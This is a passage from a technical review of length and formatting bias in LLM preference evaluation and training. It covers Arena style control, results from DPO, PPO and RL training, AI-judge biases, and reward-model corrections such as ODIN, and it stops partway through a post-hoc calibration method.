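When models were compared at equal length and style, four assistants that had tied for sixth ended up between fourth and eighteenth. The two that fell were small, cheap models whose high ranks had puzzled many users. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Grok-2 mini fell from fifth to thirteenth.

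The length coefficient also gives a rough estimate of how much of a preference-training gain on Arena could come from length. Suppose a trained model beats its SFT version in 60% of votes with answers that are one standard deviation longer. Subtracting 0.249 from the log odds lowers the win rate to 54%, which removes more than half of the lead. If the trained model had won 80% of votes, the same adjustment would lower its win rate to 76%. Length can therefore account for most of a narrow lead, but not most of a wide one unless the difference in length is also very large.

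### Tone and later changes to Arena

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added two features to the four from 2024: the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Very positive answers had a coefficient of +0.029 and neutral ones −0.026. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero (−0.004), which suggests that voters who seemed to favor emojis were responding to something else that came with them.

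In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This figure doesn't adjust for which assistant wrote the answer, so it overstates the effect of tone if the more cheerful assistants were also better. The effect of tone also depends on the prompt. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask an assistant to insult them and are disappointed when it holds back.

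With all the controls in place, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental Llama to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly available version to the site and tightened their rules.

The preferences behind these corrections seem to change slowly. The length coefficient was 0.238 in April 2025, close to the 0.249 of the year before. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, by LMArena, the company that took over the site from LMSYS, found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes up to July 2025. However, in August 2025 the operators noticed that style had different effects on answers based on web search. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they made the uncorrected ranking the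 default for search while they studied the difference.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, style control remains part of its method in 2026. The full leaderboard history that Arena released in April 2026 has versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, so readers can see how much the correction changes any given rank. Outsiders can also rerun the ranking with features they choose, using *Arena-Rank*, a package that LMArena made public in December 2025.

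Arena has since used the same technique to correct for biases unrelated to style. In 2026, it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns. In May, it added a feature for each bias to the regression.

### Votes during ordinary conversations

Arena's visitors know they are comparing models, which may lead them to judge answers differently from people who just want help. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) collected votes from users during ordinary conversations. The company's chat application occasionally shows two anonymous answers to a message, one from the model the user has been talking to, and asks which is better. Users can skip the comparison, but only before they see the answers.

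In the raw votes, longer answers won much more often. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%, with ties making up the rest. These figures also reflect differences between the models. Two answers that far apart in length are also unlikely to have the same content, since 2,000 tokens is well over a thousand words, and one answer may be a full report and the other a brief reply.

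Scale AI added differences in length, Markdown formatting and loading time to its Bradley-Terry model as features. All three had positive coefficients. Controlling for length changed the ranking most. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat took first place. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth when Scale AI controlled for length alone, and to eighth with all three controls.

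Formatting mattered most for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which often returned plain text because Scale AI did not ask it for Markdown. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Part of the apparent difference between o3 and the other models therefore came from how the application had set them up, and a sentence in the prompt asking for Markdown might have removed it. With all three controls, o3 returned to ninth place because the adjustment for loading time lowered its rank.

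The positive coefficient for loading time is the most revealing result, because hardly anyone wants to wait longer for the same answer. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but also warns that the regression may have missed something else that matters to users. Slower models often spend the extra time reasoning, and if this improves their answers in ways the other features don't capture, the regression will attribute the improvement to loading time. Controlling for loading time would then penalise a model for giving better answers, and controlling for length can do the same.

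### What the corrected scores measure

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a step between a cause and its effect. Training changes how long a model's answers are, and length affects the judge. Holding length fixed isolates the part of a model's advantage that doesn't pass through length, but only if nothing unmeasured influences both length and preference. Useful content influences both, because it makes an answer longer and is also a reason readers prefer it.

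Suppose voters have a small bias towards length that adds 0.10 to a response's log odds of winning for each standard deviation of extra length, and that the same extra length typically brings useful content that adds another 0.15. The regression has no measure of content, so it attributes both effects to length and gives a coefficient of about 0.25, almost exactly Arena's figure. Setting the length difference to zero then removes 0.15 of real quality along with 0.10 of bias. But the coefficient would also be about 0.25 if voters were responding to length alone and the extra words added nothing useful. More votes would make the coefficient more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both fit the same votes.

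LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives an example. When a question requires reasoning, an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right. An assistant that reasons in its visible answer would therefore lose credit under style control, even though the reasoning made its answer correct.

The opposite error comes from style that the regression doesn't measure. The 2024 version of style control counted headers, lists and bold text but not tone, so any advantage from a cheerful manner stayed in the assistant's score and was counted as substance. The 2025 version measures tone but not tables, confident wording or a closing offer of further help. AlpacaEval's correction covers only length, so its scores can still include gains from any of these features. Both errors can affect the same score, so a controlled win rate doesn't give a lower or an upper limit on the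 gain in substance.

A single coefficient also applies the same correction to very different requests. The same number of extra words may be welcome in a short story but annoying in a reply to a yes-or-no question. Arena acknowledges this by treating search separately, but a coefficient averaged over all text prompts will still correct some kinds of answers too much and others too little.

To clarify why length affects win rates, Hu and colleagues split the quality behind a win rate into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content, and does not depend on length. The other part, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, which varies with length. In their account, length affects a judge mainly because longer answers hold more information, which explains why GPT-4 as judge preferred detailed answers but rejected an answer pasted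 three times over.

If Hu and colleagues are right, controlling for length mostly removes differences in the amount of information and leaves differences in desirability. That is sensible to measure, but "quality without bias" is the wrong name for it. Someone who asks for an overview of a disease and gets twice as many relevant facts has received a better answer, and a length-controlled score will leave out part of that improvement. Their information mass term also counts information whether or not the reader needs it, so a high value does not by itself justify the extra length.

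Their alternative to the regression, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. Because both answers are real, nobody has to predict how the judge would have treated an answer that the model never wrote. However, matching shows only how good a model's answers are for their length, not whether that length suited the question. If a model writes 600 words where 50 would do, AdapAlpaca compares its answer with a reference of similar length and doesn't penalize the extra words.

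Only an experiment that varies length while keeping the facts the same could properly separate the effect of length from the effect of content. AlpacaEval's verbosity prompts come close, but they changed content as well as length, and GPT-4 rather than people judged the results. In 2024, LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown on Arena.

In July 2026, Arena began measuring one part of substance directly, with an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Accuracy counts for 25% by default. For a sample of comparisons, the system extracts the checkable claims from both answers, and search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood wins on accuracy. Because the system uses an average, making more claims does not in itself raise an answer's score. An answer with no checkable claims ties with an accurate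 rival and beats an inaccurate one.

The operators argue that good style is a legitimate part of a good answer, and that the real danger is a polished answer that hides mistakes. Style control addresses this danger only indirectly, by penalising polish whether or not it hides anything. In about 130,000 text comparisons, they found only a weak positive relation between an assistant's score from votes and its score for accuracy. They also note that a long answer full of facts can win a vote by seeming comprehensive while adding errors, which counting words or bullet points cannot detect.

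## Gains on tests with checkable answers

Arena's accuracy ranking still relies on AI agents to decide what is true. Other benchmarks use tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving a mathematics problem, answering a multiple-choice question, writing code that passes tests, or keeping a reply within a word limit. Bold text and extra paragraphs do not directly raise scores on these tests, so a higher score after preference training usually means the model has improved at more than presentation.

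Length and layout can still affect scores indirectly. A model that writes out its working tends to make fewer mistakes, and an automatic grader may mark a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected format, as in the mathematics experiments by Xin and colleagues.

### Results by type of task

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of preference training on 11 benchmarks. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 SFT model with DPO separately on each of 14 preference datasets. UltraFeedback gave the highest average score. The table shows scores after training on UltraFeedback's preference pairs with DPO and with PPO.

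| Model | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| DPO | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| PPO, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 |
| PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model | 55.4 | 53.9 | 47.3 | 72.3 | 91.9 | 55.8 |

Factuality scores on MMLU's exam questions hardly changed, staying between 54.7 and 55.7 after DPO across all 14 datasets. Reasoning scores rose by three to six points and coding scores by one to three.

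The two largest gains are harder to interpret. The instruction-following score combines IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, with two versions of AlpacaEval, which an AI judge scores, so much of that gain could come from a higher AlpacaEval win rate. The truthfulness score comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. A model can improve on it by no longer repeating a myth, without learning new facts. This may be why truthfulness rose 13 points while factuality stayed flat.

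UltraFeedback was also the dataset with the best results. Half of the datasets lowered the coding score, and none raised it by more than 1.5 points. Training with DPO on about 34,000 votes from the 2024 Chatbot Arena release raised the instruction-following score by 6.5 points, but it lowered the coding score by 7.4 points and the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

Ivison and colleagues trained models on the same preference pairs with PPO and with DPO. The PPO models scored higher by an average of 1.3 points on reasoning and 2.9 on coding. They were also far more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step, which Ivison and colleagues suggest as a reason for the better reasoning scores. If so, some of the reasoning gain came from writing more, but the extra text helped the models reach the right answer.

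### Newer models, stage by stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 family of models along with their training data and intermediate versions. The Instruct models, which answer without a separate reasoning trace, were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards that came mostly from checking answers.

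| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code run against tests) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
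| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO added 12 to 15 points on both mathematics tests. It also doubled the 7B model's win rate, but barely changed its coding score and had almost no effect on IFEval at either size.

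In many of the pairs behind these gains, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller. No rater compared the answers, so a model trained on these pairs learns the difference between a strong model and a weak one. The resulting gains do come from DPO, but they are little evidence of what a model can learn from people's votes.

The gain also doesn't come just from imitating the stronger model. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered an early version of the 7B reasoning model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a weak one, raised it to 72.9.

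Length contributes to some of these scores. Larger models write longer answers, so the chosen answers in these pairs tend to be longer. When Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length for chat and multi-turn pairs, the trained model wrote less and scored lower on AIME and MATH. The PopQA gain may have a similar cause. The team scored PopQA by exact-match recall, which normally gives credit if the right answer appears anywhere in the response, so a response that mentions more names has more chances to include it.

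### Preference pairs and verified rewards

Most recent models go through both kinds of training, so a final score doesn't show which one helped. Ettinger and colleagues separated their effects by training the 7B reasoning model with DPO, with RL, and with both. Its average score on ten checkable benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RL added, and 74.1 with both.

DPO raised LiveCodeBench scores by 7.3 points and RL raised them by 2.9. RL raised IFEval from 77.9 to 82.8, while DPO lowered it to 75.9. These figures come from single runs, and repeated runs of IFEval typically vary by almost a point. The RL stage also included chat prompts scored by an AI judge, so its gains are not purely due to training on verified answers.

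The Swiss Apertus project separated verified rewards from preference training more cleanly by putting the verified rewards first. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL stage whose rewards came only from checking or running the model's output, followed by DPO on an AI judge's preferences. The project used online DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model, which wrote 12 answers to each prompt. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the answers for helpfulness, and DPO trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst.

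This raised MATH from 39.7 to 44.6 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 43.0 to 49.4. The model wrote both answers in each pair, so it could not learn from a stronger model's text. That makes Apertus better evidence than Olmo that judgments about answers can improve correctness. But the judge was presumably much better at mathematics than the model being trained, so its preferences on mathematics prompts may have been close to checking whether the answer was correct.

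The two projects also differ on instructions. Starting from the same 8B SFT model, which scored 80.2 on IFEval, Xu and colleagues tried several kinds of training:

- DPO on a fixed set of pairs gave 80.0.
- Online DPO gave 86.1.
- RL with a program checking the instructions gave 85.8.
- RL followed by online DPO gave 89.6.

An AI judge with no access to the checking program was therefore as useful as the program, but only when it judged the model's own current answers. This is consistent with Olmo's results, where a DPO stage that used fixed pairs left the Instruct models' IFEval scores nearly unchanged.

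DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model's win rate much more than its other scores. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4, while its average answer length on chat benchmarks nearly doubled, from 253 tokens to 495. MMLU-Pro rose by 12.5 points, but BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by 8.5. On six held-out benchmarks, which Xu and colleagues never used to choose between versions, the average rose only from 55.7 to 56.4. The 8B model gained 2.4 points on the same six, and 70% of that gain came from AGIEval, a benchmark of exam questions.

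With the reasoning trace on, the larger model gained 2.9 points across four of these six tests, the only ones the team ran in that mode. Its small gain without the trace is therefore an uncertain estimate of DPO's effect.

A higher average can mean that a model solves new problems or that it solves the same ones more reliably. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on logic problems with machine-verifiable solutions and finds mostly an improvement in reliability. The SFT and DPO versions of its 4-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version also solved 25 that the SFT version did not, and the SFT version solved 8 that the DPO version did not. In the 27-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points. Ettinger and colleagues found more sign of new ability in Olmo, where the DPO model solved more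 AIME problems than the SFT model even when both had 32 attempts per problem.

### When win rates and test scores diverge

Like the length-aware version of GRPO described earlier, some variants of DPO raise win rates without making answers longer. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one such variant. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 44.7%, and its answers became 4% shorter. The paper's main evidence comes from three benchmarks with AI judges, and tests with known answers are a supplement.

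Ettinger and colleagues compared several sources of preference pairs on an early 7B Olmo model. Their results can show whether AlpacaEval scores rise and fall with scores on checkable benchmarks. Their overall average includes AlpacaEval, so the table separates it from the other eight benchmarks, all of which are checkable.

| Preference pairs for DPO | Average of eight checkable benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
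|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 55.4 | 23.8 |
| Pairs from the previous Olmo generation | 58.1 | 35.2 |
| New answers from stronger models, ranked by a newer GPT judge | 56.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer as the rejected one | 58.7 | 47.0 |
| A large model's answer over a small model's | 59.0 | 46.1 |
| GPT-ranked and large-over-small pairs combined | 61.7 | 49.8 |

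Pairs from the newer judge and stronger models doubled the SFT model's AlpacaEval score but added only one point to the checkable average, compared with nearly three for the older pairs. In the last four rows, AlpacaEval win rates vary by less than four points while the checkable average varies by more than five, so win rates alone don't show most of the difference between these datasets.

Ivison and colleagues similarly found that the better reward model depended on the test. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO produced a model that scored 58.0% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems, and 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2. With a reward model of the same size trained on a wider mixture of data, the scores were 51.5% and 31.6%. With longer training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while GSM8K and IFEval scores fell.

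Scores on tests with checkable answers can also rise while AlpacaEval falls. In the 32B Olmo Instruct model, the RL stage lowered AlpacaEval by ten points and more than doubled the AIME 2025 score. Ettinger and colleagues also ran RL on the 32B reasoning model for about three times as long as in its first release. AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same as its score after SFT.

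The win-rate gains could still reflect real improvements, because preference training may improve clarity, tone and relevance without changing scores on multiple-choice exams or unit tests. A multiple-choice answer gets the same mark whether its explanation is clear or confusing, and a unit test checks only the code, not whether the accompanying text answers the user's question.

The Olmo team also saw the opposite. Their length-limited model scored lower on mathematics than the unrestricted one, but in informal trials they almost always preferred its shorter, more direct answers. Those trials had no fixed scoring and the team knew what it was looking for, so they are weak evidence that the shorter answers were better. They do show that a developer can reasonably choose the model with the lower test scores.

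### What AI judges reward

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) challenged the use of AI judges to measure progress. It compared how eight leading models scored on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of questions with known answers, with their scores on Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, and Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an AI judge. LiveBench and HELM agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation was 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, while Chatbot Arena's was 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM.

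According to the paper's abstract, AI-judge preferences do not correlate with safety, knowledge and instruction following. These figures only weakly support that claim. They are all positive, and with only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to almost 0.9.

Feuer and colleagues then asked the judge to rate answers on five criteria as well as give an overall verdict. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges.

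| Criterion | Correlation with the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

Feuer and colleagues take this to mean that the judge gave most weight to style and completeness. But models that write well also tend to be right more often, so the verdict could correlate with either style or correctness even if the judge ignored that criterion. Style is also the vaguest of the five criteria, and a judge's style score may reflect its overall impression of the response. The result for conciseness is easier to interpret, since the judges plainly gave little credit for brevity.

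Editing the answers gives better evidence because it changes one thing at a time. The team made four altered sets of their highest-scoring model's answers. In one set, they changed an important fact in every answer. For the other three, they told GPT-4o-mini to keep the facts but make the answers repetitive and bland, compress them as much as possible, or give them a sarcastic tone. The model's Arena-Hard score fell by 13% with wrong facts, 8% with bland answers, 63% with compressed answers and 96% with sarcastic ones.

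Compressing an answer therefore hurt its evaluation nearly five times as much as adding an error. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model that may have missed many of the errors, which is a different problem from detecting them and giving them little weight. Extreme compression can also make an answer hard to follow or remove useful detail despite the instructions. In either case, a developer who trains against such a judge faces the same incentives, because a longer answer with a mistake will usually beat a terse one without a mistake.

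Finally, Feuer and colleagues took three Llama-3-8B models, each fine-tuned (SFT) on a different dataset, and trained them with DPO on UltraFeedback. They scored the resulting models on 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, grouped into three areas.

| SFT data | Change in knowledge | Change in instruction following | Change in safety | Change in Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
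| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The judge's score rose and the knowledge score fell every time. The changes in instruction following were all smaller than the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points on each score. Apart from the judge's score, the only clear improvement was the Magpie model's five-point gain in safety.

Later results on knowledge differ. DPO raised MMLU by two to three points in the Olmo Instruct models and by four to five in Apertus, while Ivison and colleagues had found no change with UltraFeedback itself. Preference training therefore does not necessarily reduce knowledge. The gap between the two kinds of score has been more consistent, and was still wide in the 70B Apertus model two years after Feuer and colleagues' study.

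## Correcting the reward model

Under PPO, GRPO and best-of-N, a policy gains from length and formatting only if its reward model gives longer or more formatted answers higher scores. Researchers have therefore tried to correct the reward during PPO, in the preference pairs, in the structure of the reward model, and in its scores after training. To assess quality, some teams trained a policy on the corrected reward and judged its answers. Others only tested the reward model on benchmark pairs, which can't show what a policy would learn to exploit.

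### Penalties, scaling and balanced data

Singhal and colleagues tested the simplest fixes, all of them on trained policies. Their length penalty changed the reward $R$ to

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where $N$ is the length they did not want answers to exceed and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of rewards. An answer of half that length gains half a standard deviation, and one of twice that length loses a full one. Another fix replaced overlong answers with random others from the batch, so that PPO never reinforced them.

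Three more fixes changed the reward model's training data. Length balancing dropped pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. Random pairing added pairs in which the rejected answer to a prompt was labeled better than the chosen answer to a different prompt. Confidence truncation kept mainly the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

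The table gives each policy's win rate against standard PPO according to the simulated annotators, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Standard PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Three times the KL coefficient | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
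| Length penalty | reward did not rise | reward did not rise | 44% (72) |
| Leaving out long answers | 48% (127) | reward did not rise | reward did not rise |
| Length-balanced data | no result | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Random pairing | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
| Confidence truncation | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |

No fix worked on all three datasets, and most of the corrected policies lost to standard PPO. But the annotators may favour longer answers, which would put policies that write less at a disadvantage. On WebGPT, three of the fixes shortened the average answer by about 40% or more, and the resulting policies still won 48% to 49% of comparisons with standard PPO, too close to 50% to count as a loss.

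Length balancing did better still on Stack, where the resulting policy won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO even though its answers were shorter than the SFT model's. Its reward model agreed with 61.9% of held-out labels, compared with 70% for the standard one, but its correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. Always picking the longer answer is right 59.6% of the time on Stack, so a reward model that stops using length loses some accuracy, and a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the correction did harm. On WebGPT, accuracy after balancing was 52.6%, close to guessing, perhaps because the reward model had little besides length to learn from.

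Random pairing also beat standard PPO on Stack, with answers of about the same length. It was the only fix that lowered the correlation between reward and length on every dataset without lowering accuracy on any of them. Chosen answers tend to be longer, so labeling rejected answers as better than chosen answers to other prompts creates more pairs in which the preferred answer is short. Random pairing also rewards relevance to the prompt, so the reward model can learn something other than length.

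*RRM* (2024) develops a similar idea more fully. It distinguishes signals that depend on the prompt from artifacts that an answer would carry into any context, such as its length, and adds pairs with answers taken from other prompts to weaken the artifacts' influence on the reward model. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), starts from a causal graph of an answer's attributes and uses a language model to write counterfactual versions of the answer. Both papers report more robust reward models and better policies. Crome depends on the language model changing one attribute without altering the others, which is hard to guarantee for length.

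### A second model that absorbs the length signal

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) left the data unchanged, trained two reward models together, and then discarded the smaller one. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The smaller one had 560 million, a higher learning rate, and random noise in the numbers representing each input token. The noise blurs an answer's meaning but leaves its length intact, so length is one of the few things the small model can still detect. The method is called a product of experts because training multiplies the two models' predictions.

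An invented example shows why this should keep the main model from learning to favour longer answers. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of pairs, and the small model has learned this while the main model still scores both answers equally. When the longer answer wins, the combined prediction already gave it an 80% chance, so the loss pushes the main model towards it with a strength of only 0.2. When the shorter answer wins, the combined prediction gave it a 20% chance, so the push is 0.8. Over 100 pairs, the 80 pushes towards length add up to 16, as do the 20 pushes away from it, so they cancel and the main model doesn't learn to favour longer answers. A reward model trained alone would start with a push of 0.5 on every pair and would learn to favour longer answers.

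PPO then uses only the main model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, standard PPO made one SFT model's answers 34% longer, while PPO with the main model made them 14% longer. Counting ties as half, human annotators preferred PPO with the main model to standard PPO 57.5% of the time, but to the SFT model only 54.2% of the time. If the difference between these rates is real, standard PPO made the answers slightly worse, and part of the correction's benefit came from avoiding that. Shen and colleagues note that they evaluated a limited number of samples, so the difference could also be due to chance.

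The method does not force the small model to learn length, or to learn only length. The small model did learn length, since a policy trained on it alone wrote answers 33% longer than the SFT model's, almost the same increase as under standard PPO. But the separation was far from complete, as the main model's correlation with length was only 16% to 24% lower than a standard reward model's, depending on the underlying language model.

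### Two outputs, one discarded

*ODIN* (2024) names length explicitly instead of hoping that a weak model will find it. Its reward model has two outputs on top of one shared network, a quality reward $r_Q$ and a length reward $r_L$. The Bradley-Terry loss uses their sum, and further terms drive them apart:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} + \lambda_L\Big(\big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell)\Big) + \lambda_O\,\big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

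Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens in an answer, $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights of the two outputs. The bracketed term is smallest when the quality reward has no correlation with length and the length reward correlates with it perfectly. The last term encourages the two outputs to use different information in the network. Setting the quality weights to zero would satisfy both terms without teaching the model anything, so the method also normalises the weights. After training, the method discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality reward alone.

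The team trained this reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The correlation between quality reward and length came out at −0.03, and accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2%, against 70.1% for a standard reward model. Splitting the held-out pairs by which answer was longer gives a less flattering result:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer |
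|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. Part of the gap in accuracy between these pairs and those where people preferred the longer answer may be legitimate, since the content of longer winners could make them easier to recognise. But bias could also remain despite a near-zero correlation between reward and length, because ODIN computes that correlation across a batch that mixes answers to many prompts. A reward can be uncorrelated with length across such a batch and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in best-of-N and GRPO.

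The policies are the stronger evidence. The team trained many of them under different settings, using PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax, and plotted the scores GPT-4 gave them against average response length. They compared the best score reached with each reward model at each length. ODIN's policies scored higher wherever answers averaged at least 210 tokens (the SFT model averaged 220), even though the standard reward model's runs had more tuning, including a cap on the reward and a length penalty.

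That penalty helped, unlike most of those Singhal and colleagues tried. It subtracted a fixed, tuned amount per token, while theirs depended on the spread of the rewards. The amount per token needed to cancel a linear effect of length $\ell$ on reward $r$ is $\text{Cov}(r,\ell)/\text{Var}(\ell)$, which changes as the policy's answers change during training. A penalty also removes only a linear relation, whereas ODIN's quality reward had almost no linear or rank correlation with length.

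Eight college students then compared answers from ODIN's policies with answers from policies trained on the standard reward model and a length penalty. The team matched the two sets of answers for average length at three levels, near 220, 238 and 265 tokens, with 60 prompts at each. The students preferred ODIN's answers at all three levels, by a wider margin as length grew. Because the average lengths were matched, this is better evidence of a gain in substance than an ordinary win rate, though the answers could still have differed in formatting.

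Policies trained with ODIN and with the standard reward model differ little on tests with known answers. On TruthfulQA, at an average of 230 tokens, the ODIN policy scored 34.6 and the standard policy 33.9, compared with 32.7 for the SFT model. Scores on MMLU and two other tests stayed within a point of the SFT model's. *ODIN* describes its policies as better at every length, but at 260 tokens the standard policy scored higher on two of the four tests.

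Removing length from the reward can also increase errors when readers want a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which length balancing and a two-output reward model each more than doubled errors on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

### Extending the method to bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-output design to formatting. They replaced the number of tokens with the number of bold words or list items, and used the same kind of correlation loss. Length is easy to correct this way because every answer has a length, but fewer than 2% of the answers in their data contain bold text. If the share is 1%, more than a quarter of batches of 128 answers contain no bold text, and a correlation with a column of zeros is undefined. In most of the other batches, only one or two answers contain any, so the correlation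 depends on the other features of those answers.

To fix this, they sorted the pairs by whether they contained the feature and skipped the correlation loss when none did. They compared this with the crude alternative of deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer, followed by its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. They removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list.

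| Correction | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 83.1% |
| Bold output, unsorted pairs | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 81.0% | 75.8% |
| Bold output, sorted pairs | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 88.6% | 83.3% |
| List output, unsorted pairs | – | 57.0% | 98.4% | 71.6% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
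| Bold and list output, sorted pairs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 82.9% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

Without sorting, correcting for bold text lowered the chat score by 14 points, while correcting for lists did not lower it. This fits the explanation, because lists were about 20 times as common as bold text. With sorting, correcting for both features at once removed nearly all of the preference for them and raised the reasoning score.

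Deleting formatted pairs removed the preference just as well, but it also removed 57% of the data, and accuracy fell in every area. The experiment doesn't show whether the missing formats or the smaller dataset caused the fall. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would have separated the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues used the corrected reward to re-rank existing models on AlpacaEval prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first, and Llama 3 70B dropped three to fifth. This confirms that formatting had affected the ranking. But they did not train a policy on the corrected reward, so the result doesn't confirm that doing so would produce better answers.

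### Subtracting a length curve from finished scores

The methods so far require training a reward model, which is expensive for anyone who wants to use an existing one. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) leaves the model alone and corrects its scores. It treats each reward as the sum of a true reward and a term that depends only on length:

$$r(x, y) = r^*(x, y) + b(\ell)$$

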